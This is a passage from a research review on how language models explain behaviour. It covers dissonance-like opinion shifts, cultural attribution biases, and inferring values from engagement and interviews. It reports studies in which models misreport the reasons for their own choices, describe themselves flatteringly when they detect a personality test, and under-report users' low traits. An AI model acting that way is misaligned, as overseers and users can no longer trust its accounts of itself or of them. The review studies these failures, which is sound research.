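| Unrelated topic | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Against Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

GPT-4o's opinion of Putin moved towards the essay it wrote whether or not it had supposedly chosen which one to write, but it moved further when it had. Harvard's *Can AI be as irrational as we are* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rated Putin's leadership 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale after choosing to write the positive essay than after choosing the negative one. The effect of choice persisted when Lehr and colleagues adjusted for Claude 3.5's ratings of the essays' quality, so better essays don't explain it.

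Psychologists attribute this kind of change in people to a wish to be consistent. Like a person who rationalizes, GPT-4o ended up with an opinion that made its earlier act look sensible. But people usually change their opinions little or not at all when they have no choice about the act. The gap in GPT-4o's opinion between the two essays was 2.32 when it had a choice and 1.76 when it was ordered to write the essay, so 76% of the gap remained.

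Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, argue that GPT-4o was only responding to the text in its context. They repeated the first of Lehr and colleagues' two studies and found that the model's ratings also moved towards the position of an essay the user had supplied. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, reply that they never claimed the model was sentient and that new data refute the criticism.

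Cummins and colleagues make a strong case that the basic effect doesn't require anything like a self. But they didn't repeat the comparison between choosing to write the essay and being told to, which was the main evidence for something like a self. The two prompts in that comparison also differed in wording, and small changes in wording can have large effects on a model. A better experiment would add conditions in which GPT-4o is told that another writer chose the essay freely or wrote it under orders. If its opinion of Putin changed by the same amounts as when it wrote the essay itself, the effect of choice would not depend on the model's own conduct.

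Authorship does matter in some tasks, however. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model changed its answer after advice 17% of the time when it could see its first answer and 33% of the time when it couldn't. This effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the visible answer to another model.

### Stated reasons and measured influences

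Testing whether a model's stated reason is the real one requires an independent measure of what influenced its choice. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, estimated this from the choices of GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-14B, each with and without extended reasoning. The models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software and named the attribute that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, which for drugs were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability.

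Freedman and Toni fitted a formula to each model's choices on 400 problems:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + β₃d₃ + β₄d₄,

where p is the probability of choosing option A, each d is A's advantage on an attribute, from −2 to 2, and each β is the weight of that attribute. The attribute with the largest βd in favour of the predicted choice counts as the main influence. Suppose that efficacy has a weight of 1 and safety 0.8, and that drug A is one level better on efficacy and two levels better on safety. Efficacy contributes 1 and safety 1.6, so safety is the main influence, even though the model generally gives efficacy more weight.

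The formula predicted 80.4% of the models' choices on new problems, but the attribute with the most influence in the formula matched the one the models named only 61.0% of the time. This match rate ranged from 37% for GPT-5-nano without reasoning on software to 85% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policies.

Some of these mismatches don't count against the models, because when the formula predicts the wrong choice, its main influence favours the option the model rejected. Freedman and Toni therefore also looked for the attribute that most favoured the option the model chose. In the quarter of cases where the top two attributes were closest, the model named an attribute other than the top one 42.0% of the time. In the quarter where they were furthest apart, it did so only 11.0% of the time. Many of the disagreements therefore occurred when the top two attributes were close, so the named attribute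 may have mattered almost as much as the top one.

Removing attributes from the problems gave more direct evidence. In 314 cases where the formula and the model's stated reason pointed to different attributes, removing the formula's attribute changed the choice 59% of the time, while removing the stated one changed it 36% of the time. The formula was the better guide to what influenced the choice, but the stated reasons were often real influences too. They also almost never included an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging. The models' explanations resemble a person's incomplete account of a decision more than a pure invention.

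Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared models' general principles with their choices in specific cases. They asked 23 general questions, each in ten wordings, and calculated

D = |P(A in a specific case) − P(A in general)|,

where P(A) is how often the model followed principle A. The average D was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. If a model endorsed a principle in 90% of its general answers, a D of 0.37 would mean that it followed the principle in only 53% of specific cases.

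Not all of these gaps are between a model's own stated and revealed preferences. One general question asks whether people care more about looks than money in a partner, and in the specific version the model plays Peter and chooses between Veronica and Flora. The model is describing people in the first answer and playing a character in the second, so a difference between them isn't hypocrisy. A better example asks whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes in jobs, then has the model choose "she" or "he" for a nurse and an engineer. A model that answers yes and then follows the stereotype has broken a principle it endorsed for itself.

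### Does giving convenient reasons mean believing them?

A model that makes up reasons for its own answers has learned what an acceptable reason sounds like, but it may not take such reasons at face value when people give them. People defend their own conduct and still doubt other people's excuses, and knowing how excuses work could even make a model better at spotting them.

GPT-4o's response to writing the Putin essays wouldn't have been enough to predict how it treats speakers with something to gain. It changed its opinion of Putin to fit its own essay, but in Wu and colleagues' second experiment it discounted recommendations from such speakers almost exactly as a rational listener would. It did much worse with the YouTube advertisements, so it isn't reliably sceptical.

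The two tendencies could still share a cause if models give too much weight to any fluent text they have just read, whether they or someone else wrote it. Cummins and colleagues' experiment suggests this, since an essay from the user also changed GPT-4o's ratings. Their experiment is therefore better evidence than the original study of how models respond to other people's words, although an essay about Putin isn't an explanation of anyone's conduct.

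Researchers could look for a connection by giving many models both Freedman and Toni's test and the photograph test. If the models that misreport their own reasons also accept false explanations most often, that would be some evidence of a shared cause, but weaker models might do badly at both. A more convincing test would be to train one copy of a model to name the attributes that influenced its choices, then check whether it became less likely to take people's stated reasons at face value.

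## Whose folk psychology do language models learn, and at what stage of training?

People in different cultures explain behaviour differently, so a model that learns folk psychology from text could learn more than one version. It could also pick up ways of explaining behaviour in post-training, where a developer chooses the examples and decides whose ratings count. Knowing which stage produced a bias would help developers correct it, because changing post-training is much cheaper than pretraining a model again on different text.

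### Murders and cartoon fish

Morris and Peng (1994), in *Culture and Cause*, showed American and Chinese students cartoons of a fish moving near a group of other fish. They asked how much the fish itself caused its movement and how much the others did. American students put more weight on internal causes, and Chinese students on external ones. The two groups explained physical events in much the same way, so they seem to have differed in their theories of behaviour rather than in their ideas about causes in general.

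Morris and Peng also compared newspaper reports of the same murders and found that reports in English said more about the murderers' character, while reports in Chinese said more about their circumstances. One murderer was a Chinese student and the other an American postal worker, so the reporters weren't just excusing their own countrymen. In a survey about murders, Chinese respondents also gave more weight to the situation and were more likely to think that different circumstances would have prevented the killings.

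The newspaper study is the most relevant to language models, because their training text includes news reports. It doesn't show which reporters were right, because nobody knows how much the killers' character contributed to the murders. The English reports may have overstated the role of character, the Chinese reports may have understated it, or both.

Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan (1999) reviewed the evidence in *Causal attribution across cultures* and concluded that East Asians infer dispositions too, but see them as easier to change and pay more attention to context. On this view, East Asians are more likely than Westerners to avoid correspondence bias as long as the situation is easy to notice. If the prompt barely mentions an order or a deadline, we expect both groups to overlook it. *Cultural Variations in Cognition*, a chapter in a National Academies volume on ageing, therefore overstates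 the difference when it says that the fundamental attribution error "fails to occur" in India, China and Japan.

Nisbett, Peng and colleagues (2001), in *Culture and Systems of Thought*, treat this as part of a wider difference between holistic thinking, which attends to the whole scene, and analytic thinking, which focuses on an object and its category. However, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, in *Self-Enhancement Mentality or Cognitive Preferences?*, describe the research on cultural differences in attribution as inconsistent, with some support for each of three competing theories. Two of the theories concern how much people flatter themselves, and the third concerns how they think.

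If English and Chinese text do differ, a model could handle the difference in two ways. Suppose that 60% of the explanations in English text refer to character, compared with 45% in Chinese text. A model that keeps the languages apart would match each of them. A model that learns a single theory from a mixture with nine times as much English as Chinese would give

0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 45% = 58.5%

in both languages. Its Chinese users would get an almost entirely English account of why people do things, in fluent Chinese.

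### The same questions in English and Chinese

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, found that models respond somewhat differently in Chinese and English. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 3.5 the same psychological tasks in both languages, 100 times each. In one task, the models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality and the environment had caused it. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, reports that the models put more weight on the situation in Chinese and on the person in English. The researchers described the study's effects overall as medium to large.

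They also added a sentence to the English prompts telling the model it was an average person born and living in China. The answers then looked much like those the models gave in Chinese. So the models could produce either style in English, and the language of a prompt may work partly as a hint about whom the model should answer as. If so, the results may reflect how models imitate people more than how they judge people.

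Sun and Wang (2025) object in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs* that Lu and colleagues tested only two models and used at most 12 items per task. They wrote 30 new stories for the attribution task and tested eight models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The prompt language made almost no difference on average (0.02 points on a seven-point scale). Chinese prompts raised Qwen3-30B's scores by 0.57 points, lowered those of GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5 by 0.18, and had no detectable effect on the other five models.

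Sun and Wang are right that two models are too few, but their own test would probably have missed the effect. As they describe the task, the models respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages, and a similar instruction had made English answers resemble Chinese ones. In their sample instructions, they also tell the model not to assume anything about personality or the environment that the story doesn't state, but correspondence bias consists of making such assumptions.

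The scoring may also have hidden a shift. Each model rated four statements about each story, and the reported differences appear to be averages over all 120 ratings. If half of the statements were about the person and half about the situation, a model that rated personal causes one point lower in Chinese and situational causes one point higher would show no difference, unless the researchers had reversed one set of ratings first.

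In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the two kinds of cause separately. Kaiping Peng also worked on the earlier studies of the murders and the fish. GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 read about an employee who was consistently late, then rated ten possible reasons from 1 to 7, some about the individual and others about the group around them. Each model did this 100 times in each language.

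| | Individual causes | Collective causes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, both languages | 4.67 | 2.81 | 1.86 |
| ERNIE 4.5, both languages | 4.75 | 3.17 | 1.58 |
| English prompts, both models | 4.74 | 2.93 | 1.81 |
| Chinese prompts, both models | 4.68 | 3.05 | 1.63 |

The gap was smaller for the Chinese model and for Chinese prompts, as the human research would suggest, but only by 0.28 and 0.18 points. For individual causes, the language effect came entirely from ERNIE, which rated them 4.84 in English and 4.66 in Chinese, while GPT-4o's ratings hardly changed. Individual causes scored far higher in every row of the table. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because repeated lateness is better evidence of a personal cause than a single late arrival.

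The effect of language on collective causes was only 0.12 points, even though d was 0.34. Here d is the difference divided by the standard deviation of one model's answers to the same prompt, and those answers vary much less than people's do. If the standard deviation had been 1, as it could easily be among people, d would have been 0.12. The effects that Lu and colleagues call medium to large are probably inflated in the same way, since they ran their models on a setting that keeps answers as similar as possible between runs.

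The models also didn't show a consistent cultural style across tasks. Hu and colleagues asked them which two of "seagull", "sky" and "dog" go together. Chinese people usually choose the related pair, seagull and sky, over the two animals. GPT-4o chose related pairs more often than ERNIE, and ERNIE chose them less often in Chinese than in English. A model that explains lateness in a slightly more Chinese way when prompted in Chinese may therefore have learned something about explanations of lateness rather than a general way of thinking.

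### Language, training text or developer?

Comparing GPT-4o with ERNIE can't isolate the effect of training text, because OpenAI and Baidu also use different annotators, instructions and rules about what an assistant should be like. Comparing two languages within one model is cleaner, but a difference could still come from post-training, for instance if most of the annotators worked in English and the model's assistant habits are weaker in Chinese.

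The prompt language does seem to affect some other judgments about people. Xu and Hu (2026) found that both GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3 gave more stigmatising answers about mental illness in Chinese than in English. Because an American and a Chinese model changed in the same direction, the developer's nationality is a poor explanation for the difference. Prompt language and the developer's nationality both seem to affect political opinions, according to PsyPost's *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*.

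In a better experiment, researchers could translate Chinese newspaper reports of a few thousand crimes into English and train one copy of a small model on the translations. They would train a second copy on reports of the same crimes by English-speaking journalists, then have both copies explain new crimes in English. Because the language, the developer and the events would be the same, a difference in how often the copies blamed the criminal's character would have to come from what the journalists wrote or from quirks of translation. Researchers could check for those quirks by training a third copy on the English reports after translating them into Chinese and back.

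Surveys of values give a rougher idea of whose writing dominates the training text. *Which Humans?* (Mohammad Atari and colleagues, 2023) treated an OpenAI model as another country in the World Values Survey, as IT Brief Australia describes. The model's answers were closest to those of Western populations, and the similarity fell with a country's cultural distance from the United States (r = −0.70). *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that the values of five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models which country to answer for brought their answers closer to those of real people for 71% to 81% of countries.

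Models can also imitate national differences in personality. In a 2023 experiment, Paweł Niszczota and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in a personality questionnaire as an American or a South Korean. It got the direction of the real differences right for all five traits, but its ratings were too high overall and varied too little.

These surveys make it likely that a model's default folk psychology is mostly that of people who write in English. This could come from the mix of pretraining text, from annotators and company guidelines, or from both. But none of the surveys asked why people do things, and someone can share Swedish views on divorce without sharing Swedish explanations for why people are late.

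### Swapping the instruction data

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) is the most direct attempt to separate the stages. Itzhak and colleagues trained two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, separately on two sets of instruction data, which are examples of requests with good answers. Tulu-2 consists mostly of conversations, and Flan covers more than a thousand language tasks. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which affect details such as the order of the examples, and tested the 12 resulting models for 32 biases.

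The logic is easiest to see for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The table shows average scores for logically valid arguments. A positive score means the bias runs in the same direction as in humans.

| | Tulu-2 | Flan |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | −0.20 | −0.23 |
| T5-11B | 0.08 | 0.10 |

The scores differ a lot between the two rows and very little between columns, so this bias depended on the pretrained model and not on the instruction data.

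To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as a point in space,

v = (v₁, v₂, …, v₃₂),

and measured the distances between points. Models from the same pretrained model were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models from different ones. Sharing instruction data made much less difference, with averages of 1.24 and 1.28. Pretraining mattered more, but models that shared it were still only about 11% closer together than models that didn't.

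The result held for six models that other groups had made from Llama 2 and Mistral. This second comparison is useful because Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B are about the same size and have a similar design. OLMo and T5 differ in size, design and training text, any of which could have caused the differences between them. Still, the experiment supports only the claim that the biases come from pretraining, not the narrower claim that they come from the text.

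It is also odd that the pretrained models showed almost no belief bias before they saw any instructions, with scores of 0.04 and −0.03, when the original assistants made from them scored −0.32 and 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues suggest that pretraining creates a hidden bias which later training brings out. They could be right, but the pretrained models may simply have been unable to do the test, and a model that is close to guessing will seem unbiased whatever it has learned. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would get 25%, OLMo got 28.6% and T5 got 23.0%.

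The experiment is little help in tracing attribution biases, because the models showed no actor–observer asymmetry beyond noise. Their average scores on Malberg and colleagues' test ranged from −0.01 to 0.03, and Itzhak and colleagues treat anything within 0.088 of zero as noise.

On the same benchmark's test of how models explain their own successes and failures, scores averaged 0.10 for OLMo models and 0.11 for T5 models. Grouped by instruction data instead, they averaged about 0.08 for Tulu-2 and 0.14 for Flan. If anything, this suggests that the instruction data matters more than pretraining. But the three T5 models trained on Flan, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 0.03, 0.14 and 0.30, so the difference could easily be chance. The finding that pretraining matters more is therefore based on other biases, and we can't assume that it applies to how models explain people.

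Itzhak and colleagues also varied a milder form of training than companies use now. Their models learned by imitating example answers, without learning from people's ratings or from long practice on tasks with rewards. In the main experiment, the researchers used a method that takes less compute than full training but adjusts the model less freely. Heavier post-training could influence biases more than this experiment suggests.

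### Flattering self-descriptions

Assistant training more plausibly affects how models describe themselves. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item personality questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch. With 20 questions per batch instead of one, GPT-4 described itself as more outgoing, open, conscientious and agreeable, and as less neurotic. The average change was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

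The likely reason is that several questions together look like a personality test. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 could identify the source of five random questions more than 90% of the time. When Salecha and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey, one question had about the same effect as five without the warning. Rewording the items made little difference, but turning them all into negative statements cut the effect roughly in half, so part of the effect may have been a tendency to agree.

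The effect was larger in newer and bigger models. Going from one question to ten changed the answers by 0.48 standard deviations for GPT-3.5 and 1.06 for GPT-4. The change was 0.29 for Claude 3 Haiku and 0.62 for the larger Claude 3 Opus, and it rose from 0.18 in Llama 2 to 0.98 in Llama 3. Both Llama models had 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain that increase. Meta had changed both the pretraining text and the post-training, and Salecha and colleagues don't identify the cause.

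These figures measure how much a model's answers change, not how flattering they are, so a model that described itself as perfect from the first question would score zero. *The Personality Trap* (2026) also notes that researchers disagree about whether such questionnaires suit language models at all.

The models could have learned to do this from text, since people present themselves well on personality tests too. But the models in the swapping experiment give some reason to suspect post-training. They had learned from a great deal of human text and from example answers, but not from people's ratings of the models' answers. They answered true-or-false questions about themselves, including statements that Malberg and colleagues took from older tests of self-flattery, such as "I'm always willing to admit it when I make a mistake". Their average scores were between −0.03 and 0.05, which shows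 no sign of self-flattery. However, they were much weaker than GPT-4 and took a different test, so the comparison doesn't prove that post-training is the cause.

Assistants may flatter their users in the same way. In *PACIFIC* (2026), a model had to infer people's personality traits from their stated preferences. It correctly identified every high score, such as high openness to new experiences, but only 0% to 40% of low ones, depending on the trait. Its overall accuracy was 54.5%, not much better than the 50% it would get by always answering "high" if half of the scores were high. When it was given people's choices between answers instead of their stated preferences, its accuracy rose to 85.7%.

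The researchers blame training on human feedback, which may teach a model that calling someone closed to experience is an insult. That is sensible, and the recovery with choices suggests that the model could recognise low scores. But preferences and choices also contain different information, and the explanation needs a comparison with a model without that training. The lack of such a comparison also weakens Hu and colleagues' claim about ERNIE 4.5. Asked in English to imagine being a person and rate how often it would ideally feel various calm, pleasant emotions, ERNIE gave the highest possible rating in all 100 runs. No group of people would do that, and a cheerful assistant persona may well explain the ratings, but Hu and colleagues tested only the finished assistants.

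### How much comes from text?

For most of these tendencies, it is plausible but not established that models inherited them from human text. The summary below combines the evidence on training with the earlier results.

| Tendency | Most relevant evidence | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| Over-attributing behaviour to character | Small differences between languages in some models | Unclear, since nobody has measured the bias properly |
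| Giving attitudes and party too much weight | Text often mentions these links without their size | Probably text |
| Making simulated people too alike | Assistants predict too much agreement on questions that divide people | Post-training, at least in part |
| Attributing kind motives to whistleblowers | Models are kinder than people | Possibly post-training |
| Playing partisans as hostile | Two pretrained models showed less hostility than people | Not simply text |
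| Describing itself too favourably | Larger effect in newer assistants | Probably post-training |
| Making up reasons for its own choices | Tests mostly of finished assistants | Unknown |

Models' charity about people's motives is the hardest case to explain by text alone, because people write so many complaints and so much gossip. A developer could easily produce it in post-training by rewarding polite, generous answers. But a model could also have learned its charity from text, because writing about whistleblowers may be kinder than what people privately think of them. Journalists and film-makers tend to treat them as heroes. Wu and Shi probed Gemma 4 12B and found little unexpressed suspicion, so if post-training is responsible, it probably changed what the model infers and not only what it writes.

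Post-training is also a good explanation for agents that blame themselves instead of the user, since people rarely write that way about their own failures. It is unclear whether the larger Llama models' preference for internal causes comes from pretraining text or post-training, because those models had more capacity to learn from text and also went through assistant training.

An open model whose developer has released a copy from every stage of training would make it possible to check. The bakery story would work, with one change, because a purely pretrained model is unreliable at answering questions but good at continuing text. Researchers could end the story with "Left to choose for herself, Mina would bake" and compare the probabilities of the next word:

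P = P(rye) / [P(rye) + P(wheat)].

With the log of 40 apprentices, the right answer is 62.5%. If the pretrained copy and every later copy give 75%, the error comes from pretraining. If the pretrained copy gives 63% and the figure jumps to 75% after training on human ratings, the ratings are the better explanation. Language models also tend to repeat words they have just seen, so the test needs a version in which another apprentice bakes the rye and the last sentence is still about Mina. Choi, Nisbett and Norenzayan's account of people would predict that salient circumstances count for more in Chinese. Running the test in Chinese as well, once with the lottery in the first line and once with it in the middle, would check this.

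## How would these biases distort inferred values?

Different attribution biases would distort a model's picture of people's values in different directions. A model that relies too much on stated reasons would infer values that resemble people's ideals and excuses. A model with correspondence bias would treat what people have to do as what they want to do. One that assumes people are rational, as some models do when they predict choices between gambles, would treat mistakes as preferences, and one that interprets people too charitably would miss spite and self-interest. Some of these errors can cancel out, which makes them harder to find and fix.

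### Why does he order takeaway?

Suppose that a man orders takeaway most nights. He tells an assistant that he would rather cook but works late. There are at least three possible explanations:

- A: he prefers takeaway.
- B: he prefers cooking, and his shifts prevent it.
- C: he prefers cooking, but gives in to temptation.

An assistant should respond differently to each. It could find him better restaurants if A is true, meals he can cook at the weekend and reheat if B is true, and a way to make ordering less tempting if C is true.

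Suppose that all three are equally likely at first and fit his orders equally well, with a probability of 0.3 each. They differ in how likely he would be to make his statement. If B is true, the probability is 0.9, because he is just describing his life. If C is true, it is 0.6, because he does want to cook and late shifts are a less embarrassing reason than a lack of willpower. If A is true, it is 0.3, because he could simply say he likes takeaway, but cooking sounds more respectable. Bayes' rule gives

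P(A) = (0.3 × 0.3) / (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 17%.

The same calculation gives 50% for B and 33% for C. The table compares this careful reader with readers who make various mistakes.

| Reader | A: prefers takeaway | B: shifts prevent cooking | C: temptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 17% | 50% | 33% |
| Takes the statement at face value | 3% | 58% | 39% |
| Neglects the shifts | 29% | 14% | 57% |
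| Assumes people do what they want | 23% | 69% | 8% |
| Makes all three mistakes | 17% | 50% | 33% |

The reader who takes the statement at face value thinks that a man who prefers takeaway would hardly ever claim otherwise, and lowers the probability of such a claim from 0.3 to 0.05. If he does prefer takeaway, an assistant that reasons this way will keep sending him recipes.

The reader who neglects the shifts thinks that late work wouldn't stop someone who really wanted to cook, and cuts the fit of B from 0.3 to 0.05. Correspondence bias alone would therefore make it seem more likely that the man prefers takeaway, but it would raise the probability that he gave in to temptation by more. If the reader also assumes that people do what they want, and cuts the fit of C to 0.05 too, the probability that the man prefers takeaway rises to 55%.

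A reader who makes all three mistakes gets exactly the right answer, because each mistake happens to divide the support for a different explanation by six. A model could therefore pass a test like this one with all of its biases intact. If the man never explained his orders, the right answer would be 33% for each explanation, but the same reader would put A at 75%. Fixing one bias could also make the answer worse. If a developer trained this reader to doubt people's statements properly but didn't correct the other two mistakes, its estimate for A would move from the correct 17% to 55%.

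Charity affects which explanations a reader considers in the first place. Suppose that the man shares a flat and has agreed to cook every other night. He may want to get out of his share, and late shifts would work as well as an excuse for that as they do as a true reason under B. If this fourth explanation starts out as likely as each of the others and also makes the statement 90% likely, its probability is 33%. A charitable reader who starts by thinking it a tenth as likely as each of the others ends up at 5%. That mistake harms the flatmate if the assistant then helps the man write a sympathetic message about his workload. A model could be right to refuse to help people act on spite or take advantage of others, but it can't do this if it doesn't detect the motive.

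### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies have long had to choose between relying on what users say they want and relying on what they do. A feed that ranks posts by engagement, such as replies, reposts and time spent reading, treats behaviour as a revealed preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this on Twitter (now X) in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023, they collected, for each of 806 users, the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

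Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform when tweets are ranked by engagement. Yet users valued the ranked tweets only slightly more than the newest ones (by 0.06 standard deviations), and they valued the ranked political tweets less (by 0.18). The ranked political tweets were also much angrier (by 0.75 standard deviations). An observer who inferred people's political tastes from their engagement would conclude that they wanted more anger, even though they said they wanted fewer of the political tweets the ranking selected.

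The users' stated preferences were also biased. Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side but about the same amount towards the other side, and it had fewer tweets from political opponents. The feed could draw on only about 20 tweets per user, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few polite tweets from opponents to choose from. Still, using stated preferences did not produce the balanced feed that many people say they want.

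More recently, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues found a similar mismatch in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), which surveyed 715 X users about 19 values, such as humility and hedonism. According to Stanford's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026), posts that conflicted with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts that matched them. Angry replies seem to be part of the reason. Epstein told 404 Media that there is some evidence that the algorithm learns more from replies than from more common kinds of engagement. If people reply to posts that offend them, the algorithm treats those replies as evidence that they want to see more such posts.

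In a two-month experiment, a feed gave less prominence to toxic posts and to people who post constantly (Northwestern, 2026). Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before. This makes it less plausible that people secretly enjoy the posts that make them angry, because seeing fewer of those posts should then have made the platform less enjoyable. It doesn't settle the matter, since enjoyment is also self-reported.

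### When more engagement means less benefit

Companies could make this mistake even if they cared only about their users' happiness. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party where a guest has eaten a whole bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, but the guest might be hoping somebody will take it away.

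In their model, each user has a reflective self and an impulsive self. After each post, the reflective self stays interested with probability q, and the impulsive self wants one more post with probability p. A post is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested, and nothing afterwards. Reading it always costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. If the user visits the platform at all, then on average

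posts read = 1 / (1 − q) + p / (1 − p)

benefit = (v − W) / (1 − q) − pW / (1 − p).

Suppose v is 2, W is 1, q is 0.8 and p is 0. The user reads five posts and gets a benefit of 5. If the platform finds posts that hold the user's real interest for longer, q rises to 0.875, the user reads eight posts, and the benefit rises to 8. If the platform instead makes its posts more compulsive, raising p to 0.75, the user also reads eight posts, but the benefit falls to 2. A company that measures only how much people read sees the same improvement in both cases.

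If p goes above about 0.83, visiting the platform does the user more harm than good, and the reflective self stops visiting. The company would see engagement double from five posts to ten and then drop suddenly to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest this is why some of the heaviest users delete their accounts.

The model explains well how engagement can mislead, but it assumes that the reflective self's wants are the real ones. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour can't supply normative assumptions like this one. Someone who thinks an evening of silly videos is a good use of time would judge the same session differently.

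### Interviewing people about their values

The obvious alternative is to ask people, and language models can interview many thousands of them. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people for five minutes on topics such as which articles they like and when it is acceptable to steal bread. GPT-4 then predicted their answers to new questions, often more accurately than it could from preferences people had written down themselves. But this test compares what people say only with other things they say, not with what they do. If a man tells GPT-4 that he loves cooking, and it correctly predicts he will say he wants to read every article about it, the prediction counts as a success even if he never opens one.

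People's accounts of their own behaviour can differ from records of it. When Anthropic (2025) had Claude interview professionals about their use of AI, 65% described its main role as working with them and 35% as doing tasks for them. In an earlier analysis of conversations with Claude, the split was 47% and 49%. The gap may exist because people like to think of themselves as being in charge, but the two samples contained different people, and some users probably rework Claude's output after the conversation ends. The interviews with 125 creative professionals are more revealing because the contrast is within one group of people. All of them mentioned wanting to stay in control of their work, and many then admitted that AI sometimes made the creative decisions.

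A follow-up question can change the value an interviewer records. For Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, Claude asked its users what they would most like AI to do for them. Many started with productivity, but when Claude asked what that would make possible, some talked about time with their families. One worker in Colombia mentioned being able to cook with their mother instead of finishing tasks. Anthropic treats the later answer as the deeper one, and it may be. But it would also be awkward to answer such a question by naming more work. An interviewer can make some motives easier to offer than others, as the game wardens did when they suggested excuses to hunters.

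In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), talking with a language model temporarily shifted people's priorities towards a more personal focus. The model had been told not to promote any value or recommend an action. An interview can therefore change the values it is meant to measure, even if the interviewer tries to be neutral.

A long interview may also do little to help a model predict a person's choices. In *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (Su, Liu and Hu, 2026), DeepSeek models interviewed 46 adults for about an hour each. The adults then said what they would do in 25 dilemmas, and GPT-5 tried to predict their answers. It scored 40.0% with the full interview and 39.2% with no information about the person. Guessing the most common answer among the other participants scored 40.7%.

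To find out why, Su and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 search the interviews for anything that would have favoured the person's actual choice over the alternatives. It found nothing for 85% of GPT-5's errors on the multiple-choice questions. People had talked about their values in general terms, and knowing that someone values both honesty and kindness doesn't tell you what they will say about a friend's bad novel. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so the "choices" were also statements, and interviews could be an even weaker guide to what people actually do.

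In 31 of the errors, GPT-5 cited a relevant passage and drew the wrong conclusion from it. It tended to expect people to follow rules, preserve harmony and meet every obligation when they had made a more pragmatic choice. Reading people too charitably would produce similar errors in a list of inferred values, but 31 errors are too few to establish a pattern.

### Are stated ideals the better guide?

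Trusting people's ideals may not be a bias. If a smoker wants to quit but keeps buying cigarettes, the purchases don't prove that they value smoking. When people's conduct falls short of their ideals, the ideals may better reflect what they value. In that case, an assistant that learned from their conduct would help them become someone they don't want to be.

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, defend a version of this view. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in making choices and that matter for more than practical reasons. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend needs one that is open, but they value one intimate enough for a real conversation. The researchers collected such values by having a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI should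 answer difficult questions, such as a request for advice about abortion. Participants also judged which values were wiser in each situation. Afterwards, 89% felt that the process had represented them well. But people can also feel well represented by a flattering description, so this doesn't show that they live by those values.

Some systems already let people's ideals take priority. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) presents a feed in which users set the weight of each value. These feeds matched users' values and differed substantially from engagement-driven ones.

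The argument for ideals works well for explanation C. If the man gives in to temptation and wishes he didn't, his words are a better guide to his values than his orders are, and an assistant should help him cook. The argument doesn't work for explanation A, where he only claims to have the ideal. Even a sincere ideal doesn't show how much he would give up for it. He may truly want to cook, but want another half hour of sleep more, and an assistant can't choose between the two based on "I would rather cook."

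### A wish or an excuse?

To use people's ideals, a model has to distinguish wishes they would stand by from excuses. The man would stand by his wish to cook if he still had it when nobody was judging him and would give something up for it, such as an hour of television. An excuse only has to satisfy the listener. If his late shifts ended, he would probably start cooking at least occasionally if the wish was real, and otherwise he would need a new excuse.

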